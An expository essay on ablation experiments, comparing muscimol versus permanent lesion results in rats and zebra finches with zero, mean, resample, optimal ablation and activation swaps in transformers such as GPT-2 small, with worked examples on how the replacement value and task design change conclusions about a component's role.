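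Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, demonstrated the problem in living brains. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how they discovered it. The team had trained rats to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart, for a reward. Injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the part of the motor cortex that controls the paw ruined the rats' performance, which seemed to be good evidence that the skill depended on motor cortex. During one injection, Bence Ölveczky, the senior researcher, accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex and decided to destroy that area completely. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly. It had not practised in the meantime, so it is unlikely to have relearned the skill with a different part of its brain.

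The team then looked for the same discrepancy in zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better understood. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another area, HVC, which researchers believe generates the timing of the bird's learned song.

| Manipulation | Animals | Time of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| muscimol in rat motor cortex | 5 rats | 1.5 hours after injection | severe loss of skill |
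| permanent lesion of rat motor cortex | rats from an earlier experiment | 5–10 days after lesion | skill intact |
| muscimol in Nif | 5 finches | usually within 20 minutes | song lost its structure |
| permanent lesion of Nif | 5 finches | 2 days after lesion | song close to normal |

With Nif silenced, the birds sounded like young birds just beginning to learn, and like adults without a functioning HVC. This suggested that silencing Nif had disabled HVC. To rule out a leak of the drug into HVC, Otchy and colleagues injected the same dose outside Nif but closer to HVC in five birds, and these injections did not affect song.

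Next, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. They attempted this in 11 birds and destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four. In those four, HVC's resting activity fell sharply and then recovered over several hours. Song returned to its original form by the second day. Otchy and colleagues explained the recovery with a simulation of HVC as a chain of neurons, each setting off the next. Without Nif's input, many of the simulated neurons no longer reached the threshold for firing, so activity slowed or stopped partway along the chain. When the simulated neurons could adjust their thresholds to restore their usual firing rate, activity reached the end of the chain again. As the simulation predicted, the real songs had slowed and broken off early before recovering.

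If this explanation is right, Nif supplied a level of excitation that HVC was used to, and HVC produced the song. Two premises of the argument then fail. The loss of Nif removed a standing condition for the song, not information about which syllable to sing, and because the loss was sudden, it also prevented HVC from doing its own work. Otchy and colleagues call such an area permissive for the behaviour, and call an area instructive if it contributes essential information or computation that is not otherwise available. The same area can be permissive for one behaviour and instructive for another. Nif, for example, appears to be essential when a finch learns its song by imitation.

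Recovery from a permanent lesion does not seem to always mean that an area is only permissive. Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again* describes an experiment that silenced about 70% of the neurons in HVC. The finches' songs became unrecognisable, but after ten days without singing the birds suddenly sang correctly again. HVC encodes the song, so it is hardly just permissive. Perhaps the remaining neurons carried enough of the song to reproduce it once their activity had settled. Recovery is therefore weaker evidence that an area is permissive when the lesion leaves part of it working.

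Sudden interference does not always produce a misleading effect either. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) reports no measurable change in the songs of four finches when 200-millisecond pulses of light disturbed Nif's connections to HVC during singing. Muscimol acts for much longer and silences Nif itself, so the two results need not conflict. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (2022), a review of work on auditory cortex, notes that the duration of inactivation influences the size of the deficit. The size of an effect therefore depends partly on the method, even when the target is the same.

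### Replies in defence of ablation

Lesions have often located real functions. In the same birds, adult finches with lesions of HVC on both sides lose their learned song, and the obvious conclusion about HVC's function is correct. *Methods matter* (2018), a primer on interference experiments, gives another example from the rapid eye movements called saccades. Two areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, each connect directly to the brainstem circuits for eye movement. Permanent damage to either area disrupts saccades only temporarily, but damage to both causes a lasting disruption. Electrical stimulation of either area also produces saccades. In both examples, however, the lesion is persuasive because it agrees with other evidence, such as stimulation or known anatomy. A large deficit alone would not have distinguished HVC from Nif on the day of the experiment.

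A better defence is that artificial networks permit interventions that brains do not. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* (2021) found that silencing a patch of visual cortex in monkeys also destabilised the responses of neighbouring neurons outside the target. But when a researcher overwrites the output of head 9.9, the other heads in its layer compute exactly what they did before. The researcher can also run the same sentence with and without the ablation, as often as necessary. *Causal Abstraction* argues that claims about a network's structure can face the strictest experimental tests because researchers can measure and manipulate the network with perfect precision. Researchers can also build prompts that isolate one behaviour, such as the templates for the indirect object task. This is close to the control over running code that Jonas and Kording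 wanted.

These advantages support some of the four premises more than others. Precision ensures that the researcher alters only the intended component. It does not guarantee that the replacement value is harmless, that the component carried information about the input, or that later components keep working normally. Its main benefit is that a researcher can easily check the premises by repeating the experiment with other replacement values, tasks and components.

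Such checks can change the conclusion. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, chance could easily explain the evidence that a selected group of heads was specialised for the target task. Ablating those heads appeared to harm the target task more than an unrelated arithmetic task, but the comparison with randomly chosen heads gave a p-value of 0.078, and 0.274 in a rerun planned in advance. The paper concludes that neither a positive nor a null result from ablating a single head is "self-certifying".

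Networks are at a disadvantage in one respect, because ordinary ablation of a language model is sudden and gives the model no time to adjust. It therefore resembles a muscimol injection, which gave the misleading result, more than a permanent lesion. A researcher could retrain the model after the ablation, but the model might then learn to do the task in a new way, a possibility that Otchy and colleagues excluded by withholding practice. A simpler option is to preserve the input that later components normally receive. If HVC needed only a familiar level of excitation, a steady substitute for Nif's signal might have kept the birds singing from the start. Mean ablation does something similar in a language model by leaving the component's average output in place.

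## How the replacement value changes the measured effect

The replacement value used in an ablation can itself do damage. If it does, the ablation has done more than remove the information that the component carries, so the first premise of the argument is false. Researchers can check this premise by ablating the same component with several replacement values and comparing the effects.

### Deletion and spoofing

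Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can harm the model's output. The first is deletion, in which the value overwrites information about the current input that later components would have used. The second is spoofing, in which the value inserts information that is false or makes no sense in context.

Suppose resample ablation makes a name mover write a vector favouring "Susan" on the sentence about Mary, John and the apple. The model may then respond as it would to a sentence about Susan. Or the new vector may conflict with information that other components have written, such as that the only names are Mary and John. If no such conflict occurred during training, later components have not learned how to respond to it, and their outputs may become incoherent. Li and Janson count both outcomes as spoofing.

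They measure the damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's predictions and the ablated model's. This is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability in the intact model and q is its probability in the ablated one. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how much spoofing can add to the measured effect. Suppose "John" and "Mary" are each the right answer half the time, the intact model gives the right name a probability of 0.99, and one component supplies all the information about which name is right. If an ablation only deleted this information, the model should give each name a probability of 0.5, for a KL divergence of 0.64. Resample ablation instead copies the component's output from another sentence. Half the time, that sentence has the same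 answer and the model's output doesn't change. Otherwise, the model gives the wrong name a probability of 0.99, for a divergence of 4.50. The average is 2.25, about 3.5 times the divergence from deletion alone, although both procedures remove all information about the answer.

The average logit difference would not show this, because it falls from 4.6 in the intact model to 0 under both pure deletion and resample ablation. Under resample ablation, the logit difference is 4.6 on half the sentences and −4.6 on the other half. Comparisons between replacement values therefore depend on the measure, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average logit difference but both increase KL divergence.

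A more common description of the problem is that ablation produces off-distribution activations, which are activations or combinations of activations that the model does not produce on ordinary inputs. Li and Janson consider this description too blunt. One can usually recover a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any intervention creates a combination that the model never produces. Some of these combinations are harmless because later components respond to the new value just as they would have to the old one. A value can also make later components respond wrongly without being unusual, as when the model treats one ordinary sentence as if it were another.

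### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should be measured against the best performance the model could have achieved without it. If two replacement values both remove all information about the input and one does more damage, the loss of information can't explain the difference. They therefore propose optimal ablation, which writes in the constant that does the least damage:

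a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X | do(A = a)), M(X))]

Here X is an input drawn from the task, L is the KL divergence between the ablated and intact predictions, and E is the average over inputs. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. The proof is short:

1. Let g(a) be the average damage from writing the same value a on every input. By definition, a* minimises g, so g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a.
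2. Consider any other ablation that draws its replacement value independently of the input. Among the cases where it draws a particular value a, the inputs are distributed just as they are in general. The average damage in those cases is therefore g(a).
3. The ablation's overall damage is the average of g(a) over the values it draws. None of these numbers is below g(a*), so their average cannot be below g(a*) either.

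Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which only one value is drawn. The second step fails for a swap because a swap can leave some information about the input in place and so do less damage than a*.

There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent. They fit a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt and a single constant for all later positions. They leave the first position unchanged because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and so carries no information about the input. They also leave it unchanged under zero ablation, because attention heads sometimes read from it when nothing else in the text provides a strong signal, and zeroing it could disrupt something closer to a fixed part of the architecture.

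### Results on the indirect object task

Li and Janson ablated every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the indirect object task. They also ran a swap, which they call counterfactual ablation, using a partner sentence with random distinct names in place of the original ones. They think the swap is probably the best of the earlier ways to measure deletion, because the two sentences share most of their tokens and conflicts with other components should be less common.

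| Replacement | Average effect (KL divergence) | Optimal effect as a share of this effect, median component | Rank correlation with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Swap | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, the best constant found by gradient descent does about a ninth as much damage as zero, a third as much as the mean, and less than a fifth as much as resampling. Most of the measured effect would therefore disappear with a better choice of constant. The true optimum might do even less damage, since gradient descent only approximates it.

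The averages suggest that this problem is worse for the components with the largest effects. The average optimal effect is about 9% of the average mean-ablation effect, compared with 33% for the median component. Components with large effects contribute most to these averages, so their excess must be proportionally greater. The pattern is even stronger for the swap, where the corresponding figures are 12% and 88.9%, probably because a swap makes an important head promote a name from the partner sentence, which is also spoofing.

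The rank correlations measure how similarly two methods rank the components, with 1 meaning the same order. Zero ablation and the swap often rank different components as most important, while optimal ablation's ranking is the closest to the swap's. This supports optimal ablation only to the extent that the swap is a good standard. The similarity is also only in order, since the average effect under the swap is more than eight times the average under optimal ablation.

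Rankings from another experiment on the same task also depend on the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. The ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resample ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. It scored 0.699 with random noise that had the same mean and spread as a head's real outputs. The scores for noise and resampling are within each other's margins of error, so by this measure it made little difference whether the value came from a real sentence. The experiment used the same replacement values in the conditions it compared, so that random variation in the draws would not be mistaken for a difference between conditions.

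### What the excess means

When another ablation method has a larger effect than optimal ablation, Li and Janson attribute the entire difference to spoofing. This follows from their definitions, because both methods remove all information about the input.

However, spoofing in this sense covers more than inserting false content. If a head only supplies a fixed vector that later components need, zero ablation does great damage and optimal ablation does none, because the best constant is that vector. The entire effect of zero ablation then counts as spoofing, although the model does depend on the head. The gap between the two effects shows that zero ablation overstates the value of the head's information about the input, but not that the head is dispensable or that the effect is an artefact of an unnatural activation.

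A component with a large excess can still carry information about the input, because its optimal effect may be small compared with its zero effect yet be one of the largest in the network. The optimal effect is also not purely the effect of deletion. Li and Janson note that if a component always conveys strong and exact information, every constant may give later components some misleading information.

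### Why zero and mean ablation can disagree

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, separate a head's output into an average and a deviation from it:

A(x) = μ + δ(x)

The average μ is the same for every input, while the deviation δ(x) varies. Zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. The difference between the effects of the two ablations therefore reflects how the model responds to losing the average.

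One can work this out exactly for a simple case. Suppose that a component outputs a single number, that the rest of the model multiplies this number by a fixed weight m, and that damage is the squared error in the result. Writing in a constant a then does average damage

m² × [Var(A) + (a − μ)²]

where Var(A) is the variance of the component's output across inputs. The results for the usual replacement values are:

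| Replacement | Average damage, divided by m² |
|---|---|
| Mean | Var(A) |
| Zero | Var(A) + μ² |
| Resample | 2 × Var(A) |

In this case the mean is also the optimal constant. Li and Janson extend this result to components that output vectors, assuming squared error and a later computation that is linear in the component's output. Resampling increases the error twice as much as replacing the output with its mean, because the resampled value varies as much as the original. Replacing the output with zero increases the error by μ² more than the mean does, where μ is the average output, so the two give similar results when the average is small compared with the variation. Zero can also increase the error less than resampling does.

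If the assumptions behind the linear formula held for GPT-2 small, mean and optimal ablation would have the same effect, but for the median component, optimal ablation has only a third of the effect of mean ablation. Transformers are not linear, and attention, normalisation and MLP blocks can all respond to an average vector in ways that the formula does not capture.

Zero and mean ablation can even give effects in opposite directions. In May 2026 an independent researcher described an experiment on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. One feature at layer 12 responded mainly to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find its source, the researcher ablated the heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 prompts containing a repeated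 token.

Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activity by 57%, which made the head look like the source. Replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14% under this mean ablation. The researcher attributed the disagreement to zero being off-distribution. Another possibility is that the head adds a steady amount to the feature on every prompt, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation preserves.

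The result with mean ablation does not rule out a role for head 3 either. Every prompt contained a repetition, so the head's average output may have carried the signal that something had been repeated. Wang and colleagues had chosen their sentences to avoid this problem. The experiment also covered only one model and one layer, and did not include resample or optimal ablation. For a second feature, related to repeated phrasing, ablating head 6 caused a drop of about 30% with either replacement value. The case shows that changing the replacement value can reverse a conclusion about a particular head, but not how often this happens.

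### Why they often agree

Zero and mean ablation have closely agreed in other experiments, though some of these results are less informative than they appear. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, in seven language models. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units (single coordinates of the residual stream) whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated these units and recorded how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

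Across phenomena, the accuracy drops from zero ablation correlated with those from mean ablation at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Kryvosheieva and colleagues observe that average activations were within roughly 0.0001 of zero in the first five models but often significantly different from zero in GPT-2 XL.

In those five models, mean ablation therefore replaced activations with almost the same value as zero ablation did, so their agreement is expected and provides little independent evidence that zero is harmless. The mean in this experiment was also a single number, averaged over all units in all layers. An individual unit's average may be far from zero even if the overall average is tiny, because positive and negative averages cancel. Replacing each unit with its own average might have given different results.

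The control experiment, in which Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the same number of randomly chosen units, is more revealing:

| Replacement | Accuracy drop, selected units | Accuracy drop, random units |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| Mean | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

The drop for the selected units hardly changed, but the drop for random units more than tripled, so the gap between them shrank from about 6 points to about 2. Since the two replacement values were nearly identical in five of the models, most of the additional damage was presumably in Gemma and GPT-2 XL. The larger drop for random units shows that much of the effect under mean ablation may have come from disturbing the network at all, which the results for the selected units alone would not show.

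Replacing weights with their average can have nearly the same effect as replacing them with zero when the average is close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared replacement values for damaged weights in Gemma-3-1B. The average of an entire weight matrix was tiny compared with the weights it replaced, and using it instead of zero made a median difference of only about 2% in how much the model's predictions changed. Averages over single rows or columns gave a similar ordering of effects on the predictions but more variable effects on the generated text.

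A comparison on attention heads provides better evidence that an effect can survive a change of replacement value. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that support mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. They ablated the five heads they found and tested the model on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), plain arithmetic, and general language benchmarks.

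| Replacement | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 points | −60.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Mean | −36.3 points | −55.4 points | −1.0 point |

The differences between the rows are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Setting five random heads to zero lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points and left arithmetic almost unchanged. The large drops are therefore unlikely to result from zero being an arbitrary choice. The result also fits earlier work, cited by Bair and colleagues, on two of the heads that the method found. One tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The useful part of such a head's output varies between sums, and both ablations remove that variation.

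Bair and colleagues selected the five heads by the damage that zero ablation caused, so they would have missed a head that matters only under mean ablation. The comparison shows that these effects are robust, but not that the two methods would have selected the same heads.

Zero, mean and resample ablation are also likely to agree for components whose activations are usually close to zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on one sentence and close to zero on nearly all others, with an average of 0.05. Zero, the mean and a randomly drawn activation will then usually be almost the same, and each will remove nearly all of the neuron's contribution to that sentence. This may help explain a result in *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) for a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Oskin removed the neurons and attention channels that contributed most to a prediction and checked whether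 the predicted token changed. The three methods gave results within seven percentage points of each other. Oskin's own explanation is that a large contribution is gone whichever value replaces it. The choice of replacement value mattered far more when Oskin removed everything except a small circuit.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) measured effects on a graded scale in GPT-2 small, using prompts that call for a fact. Of 24 groups of components, the MLP block in the first layer had the largest effect under zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps, but how much removal and swapping differed depended on the replacement value. Changing that value can therefore change how important the top-ranked component appears without changing its rank.

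### Objections to each choice

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value and may be far from anything a component normally outputs. Oskin explains that removing components can also shrink the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number, which changes every logit. A change in one token's logit may therefore reflect this rescaling instead of lost information about that token.

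The best defence of zero ablation is that it removes a group of heads' entire contribution, including the steady part that mean ablation preserves, and Park and colleagues wanted to study the effect of complete removal. They add that a suitable average is hard to construct for open-ended mathematics problems because the prompts vary so much in length, content and stage of reasoning. In a pilot experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mean ablation of either of two groups of five heads lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50. Park and colleagues preferred zero ablation partly because mean ablation had not shown a difference between the groups. This is a weak reason, since the groups may have been about equally important. But they interpret a large effect only as evidence that completely removing the heads harms performance, and zero ablation can support that claim.

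Mean ablation keeps a component's steady contribution, but the average may be a value that no input produces. Suppose a component writes +1 when "John" is right and −1 when "Mary" is right, and a later component operates only if it receives a value of size 1. If the two names are equally common, the average is 0, so mean and zero ablation have the same effect. Both stop the later component, although the size of the signal never carried information about the name. Agreement between zero and mean ablation therefore doesn't show that either is harmless. Resample ablation would write +1 or −1 and keep the later component running.

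The average also depends on the inputs used to compute it, which may have been a problem in the Gemma experiment. Li and Janson found a subtler version of this problem. Their prompts differed in length, and only the longest reached the last position, so the average there was that prompt's own activation. They corrected this by pooling the later positions.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with one it produces on another input. The replacement is a value the component can produce, but it may still combine with the rest of the network's activations in unusual ways. The main drawback is that the replacement carries content from the other input, which can make the model confidently wrong instead of uncertain. Averaging over many draws makes the estimate more stable but does not remove this problem.

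Optimal ablation minimises such costs but can hide a real dependence. Return to the component that supplies all the information about whether "John" or "Mary" is right, and suppose now that the intact model is always certain and correct. If "John" is right in a fraction f of the sentences, the best constant would make the model give "John" a probability of f every time. The average KL divergence is then

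−f × log(f) − (1 − f) × log(1 − f)

The optimal effect is 0.69 if the names are equally common but only 0.06 if "John" is right 99% of the time. The component does the same thing in both cases, but in the second a constant that favours "John" is nearly always a good substitute. A small optimal effect may therefore reflect a lack of variety in the test sentences. The random names in the indirect object task reduce this problem, but it could be serious for a task where most prompts have the same answer.

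The constant might also cause the model to use a different method. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimising the constants of a reduced network may bring out mechanisms that the intact model did not use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. This seems reasonable in general, but it may not hold for a particular component.

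Researchers could in principle avoid choosing a replacement value by training the network to treat zero as neutral. Dropout, a training technique that sets random parts of a network to zero, has roughly this effect. But Li and Janson point out that retraining produces a different model from the one the researcher wanted to explain, and that dropout tends to make the network spread the same computation over many components, which makes individual functions harder to find.

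Comparing the effects of different replacement values is more informative than considering each effect separately. If ablating a component has a large effect even with the optimal constant, no fixed vector can adequately replace the component's output, and the model probably uses the way that output varies between inputs. If the effect is large with zero but nearly disappears with the optimal constant, and the test inputs are varied enough, zero may have been a harmful value to insert, or the model may need a constant contribution that the component normally supplies.

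## Carrying the answer versus keeping the computation running

The argument's second premise is that the lost information was about the current input. This is false if the component only supplies something the computation needs on every input. Zeroing such a component may ruin the model's answer as thoroughly as zeroing one that identifies the right name. But swapping its output between two inputs should do almost nothing, because its output is nearly the same for both.

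### Contrast and level

In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Abdallah Khemais works out how swaps and ablations differ in a simplified model. Each component adds a number to a margin, and the sign of the margin determines which of two answers the model gives. For the sentences about the apple, the margin could be the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary". If sentence A should continue with "John" and sentence B with "Mary", the model gets both right when the margin is positive on A and negative on B.

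Suppose a component adds c(A) to the margin on A and c(B) on B. The effects on B are then:

copying the component's output from A into B: margin changes by c(A) − c(B)

ablating the component on B: margin changes by −c(B)

The swap measures how much the component's activity differs between the two inputs, and the ablation measures how active it is on one of them. A component can be highly active on both inputs with no difference between them, or barely active on the ablated input but very different on the other, so either effect can be large when the other is small.

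An invented model contains both cases:

| Part | Adds on A | Adds on B |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier 1 | +3 | −1 |
| Carrier 2 | +3 | −1 |
| Offset | +10 | +10 |
| Fixed bias | −10 | −10 |
| Margin | 6 | −2 |

The model answers correctly on both sentences. Interventions on its parts give these margins:

| Intervention | Margin on A | Margin on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −2 |
| Set the offset to zero | −4 (wrong) | −12 |
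| Swap the offset | 6 | −2 |
| Set the offset to its mean | 6 | −2 |
| Set one carrier to zero | 3 | −1 |
| Swap one carrier | 2 | 2 (wrong) |
| Set both carriers to zero | 0 | 0 |

On A, zeroing the offset lowers the margin by 10 and flips the answer, while zeroing a carrier lowers it by only 3. Ranking components by this effect would put the offset first by far. But the offset adds 10 whichever name is right, so it provides no information about which one is right. Swapping its output between A and B changes nothing, and neither does mean ablation, since its mean is also 10. But copying one carrier's output from A into B raises the margin on B from −2 to 2 and flips the answer, even though zeroing the same carrier on B leaves the answer correct. Khemais constructs similar cases with any number of carriers from two up.

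The gap between the two margins is 8 in the intact model and still 8 after the offset is removed (−4 against −12). The damaged model distinguishes the sentences as well as before, but both margins are now negative. When both carriers are removed, the gap is zero and the model cannot distinguish the sentences.

Khemais's equations separate these two kinds of damage. Let m be the average of c(A) and c(B), and let d be the contrast c(A) − c(B). Ablating the component changes the margins by:

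on A: −m − d/2

on B: −m + d/2

The term m shifts both margins together, and d closes the gap between them. The offset has m = 10 and d = 0, and each carrier has m = 1 and d = 4. A simple check is to ablate the component on both members of a pair and see whether the gap survives. If it does, the ablation has only shifted the output. If the gap disappears, the component may carry the answer, or it may only supply a standing condition that a later component needs.

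### Shifts in trained networks

Khemais also proves that removing a set of components moves the margins of two inputs to their midpoint if and only if the set carries the entire contrast and its removal causes no shift. The model then treats the two inputs identically and gets exactly one of them wrong, and the sign of the midpoint determines which. If the removal also causes a shift, the shift can move both margins to the other side of zero, so that the model gets the other input wrong instead.

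Something like this happened in a small transformer that Khemais trained to look up values. Each prompt listed three key-value pairs, followed by a marker and a key. One marker meant the key was plain, and the other meant a fixed code had replaced it with a different key, which the network had to decode before looking up the value.

| Ablation | Plain keys | Coded keys |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head | decoded anyway, and so answered wrongly, on 93% | right on 96% |
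| The same head and the MLP block in its layer | right on 99.7% | read as plain, and so answered wrongly, on 97.7% |

A researcher who tested only plain keys would have found that removing the head was disastrous but removing both the head and the MLP block was harmless. For the larger ablation, Khemais measured a shift of 6.3 against a midpoint of 4.2, so the components' level was large enough to matter. The ablation targeted the directions in which the components' activations differed between the two kinds of prompt. Deleting a direction also deletes any constant a component writes along it, so even a targeted ablation can remove a component's level along with the contrast between prompts.

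In another network trained on the same task, swapping the output of the first layer's MLP block flipped 85% of answers, but ablating it left 57% of answers correct on the affected kind of prompt. Khemais describes the block as sufficient to change the answer but far from necessary for the right one. "Far from necessary" seems too strong, because nearly all the wrong answers came from reading a coded key as plain, and 57% is not much better than guessing between those two readings. The swap and the ablation clearly measured different things, but the network still depended heavily on the block.

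### Swapping and zeroing the same component

Guo, Du and Chen, in *Beyond Importance*, turned the difference between swapping and zeroing into a measurement on GPT-2 small. They divided the model into 24 groups, consisting of the attention heads of each layer and the MLP block of each layer. They then took 500 prompts that call for a fact and paired each with a donor prompt. For each group, they replaced its output at the final position with its output on the donor, and in a separate run with zero. If Y is the logit difference between the correct answer and a chosen wrong one, their indices are:

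swap index = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 × Var(Y))

zero index = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 × Var(Y))

signed index = swap index − zero index

The signed index is positive when wrong content does more damage than no content, which Guo and colleagues interpret as a sign that the group transports content. It is negative when no content does more damage, as one would expect if the group mainly supplies a standing condition.

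The first MLP block ranked 1st of the 24 groups on the swap index, but only 9th by zero ablation, 11th by the size of its own term in the logits, and 13th by a gradient-based estimate of importance. Its signed index was 0.103, and its swap index was 2.31 times its zero index. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the intact model's top prediction was "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced this block's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to 95th.

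The two rankings use different measures as well as different interventions, so the difference in rank is less striking than it looks. The zero-ablation ranking apparently used the average fall in the logit difference, where rises on some prompts cancel falls on others. The swap index squares each change first, so nothing cancels. On the squared index, the first MLP block ranks highest under zero ablation too. The modest average effect did hide a component that matters for this task, but squaring the zero-ablation effects would have revealed it without a swap.

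Another experiment gives some independent support for ranking the groups by swapping. Guo and colleagues kept only two of the 24 groups and zeroed the rest at the final position. Keeping the top two by swapping (the first MLP block and the attention heads of layer 9) preserved 78.5% of the average logit difference, compared with 26.4% for the top two by zeroing. Accuracy was 70.0% and 57.4%, respectively. With four groups, however, the ranking by zeroing gave slightly better accuracy, and with eight the two rankings were nearly equal.

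The signed index also needs careful interpretation. Guo and colleagues divide a group's output into a constant part and a part that varies with the prompt. Let N be the square of the constant part's effect on the logit difference, and let C be the variance of the varying part's effect. If later computation is roughly linear, then:

swap index ≈ C / Var(Y)

zero index ≈ (C + N) / (2 × Var(Y))

A group with no constant part therefore has a swap index twice its zero index, for the same reason that resampling does twice the damage of mean ablation in a linear model. The signed index is positive whenever C is greater than N, so a group with a negative index may still carry a good deal of content. The formulas also imply that the swap index cannot exceed twice the zero index. The measured ratio of 2.31 is slightly above this limit, and the first MLP block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model, had a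 ratio of 5.37. Some of the extra damage from wrong content must therefore come from effects the linear model leaves out, or from error in the estimates.

### What the first MLP block carries

A positive index does not show what the content is. To find out, Guo and colleagues chose donors that shared part of the original prompt. Each fact has a subject, such as Yahoo! Tech, and a relation, such as "is owned by". If a component carries only the relation, a donor with the same relation should do little damage. The experiment used 141 pairs of each kind and gave these swap indices:

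| Donor shares with the original | First MLP block | Attention heads of layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| The relation | 0.081 | 0.067 |
| The subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |

Swapping the MLP block had less than half as much effect when the relation stayed the same, while keeping the subject the same made much less difference. The attention heads showed the opposite pattern. Guo and colleagues conclude that the block mainly carries the relation and the heads mainly carry information retrieved about the subject.

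Part of the result for the MLP block might have a simpler explanation. At the final position, the block receives the embedding of the last word and the output of a single layer of attention. The two prompts in the Yahoo example end in "by" and "in", and a donor with a different relation will often end in a different word. The block may therefore carry little more than the identity of the last word. That is information about the input, so the second premise holds, but carrying it is much less than retrieving the fact.

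To test whether the swapped content changes the logits directly or through later components, Guo and colleagues repeated the swap while holding the outputs of the late attention heads and MLP blocks at their original values. This removed 0.82 of the squared effect on the logit difference (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.86), including 0.57 that was removed only by holding the MLP blocks and 0.17 only by holding the attention heads. Most of the effect therefore depends on late components processing the altered content, which it would not if the first block wrote a finished answer into the stream.

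On the indirect object task, the same block had a signed index of −0.122, so removing its output did more damage than replacing it with a donor's output. The attention heads of layers 9 and 10, where the name movers are, had indices of +0.446 and +0.237. This difference makes sense if the first block mostly carries the last word. Sentences like the one about the apple end in "to" whichever name is correct, so the block's output at that position would be nearly the same for all of them. If so, the block is close to a standing condition for choosing the name, although its output is informative when the prompts require different kinds of fact.

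Based on these results, ablation can have a large effect because it removes a standing condition, such as the offset in the invented model. Ablating a component that carries content can also have only a modest effect, either because the component's level is low on the tested input or because its effects cancel in the average.

### Components that copy the answer

A component may only pass the answer along even if swapping its output moves the model's output towards the donor's answer. If one head computes which name is right and a later head copies the result to the final position, swapping the later head's output could flip the answer as reliably as swapping the first head's.

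TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, provides an extreme case. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports the results of replacing the vector at the position where the model forms its prediction with the one from a donor run, on a task that requires multiplying two numbers. The swaps recovered almost none of the donor's prediction in early layers but about 100% at layer 17. The vector therefore contained everything needed for the prediction by layer 17, but the multiplication could have happened in any earlier layer.

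Better donors can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose a prompt lists 3, 8 and 5 and asks for the smallest number, and a donor asks for the largest. If swapping a head changes the answer from 3 to 8, the head may carry the instruction to find the largest number, or it may just carry "8". *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) proposes two controls. The first is a donor that has the same answer, 8, but requires a different computation, such as finding the second number in the list. If that donor moves the output just as much, the head has probably transferred the answer. The second is a donor that requests the original computation in different words, to check that the effect doesn't come from the change in wording. The paper also requires the swap to change which answer ranks first, since a small change in probability shows only that the swap affected the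 model.

*Activation Transport Operators* (2025) instead tests whether a later layer's contents could simply have been carried forward from an earlier layer. It fits a linear map that predicts the residual stream at the later layer from the stream at the earlier one. If the map predicts a feature well, and its prediction works in place of the real feature, the layers in between may only have passed the feature along. If the map fails, they probably computed something new. The test is imperfect because a linear map can also add several signals together, which may be a real step in the computation.

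### Interactions between components

Khemais's formulas assume that ablating one component leaves the contributions of the others unchanged, which is not true in a transformer. For a head and the MLP block in its layer, Khemais derives the error this causes in the block's output:

error = g(r − h) − g(r)

Here r is the stream that the block normally reads, h is the part of the head's output that the ablation removes, and g is the normalisation step and the MLP block together. Ablating only the MLP block does not cause this error, because h is then zero.

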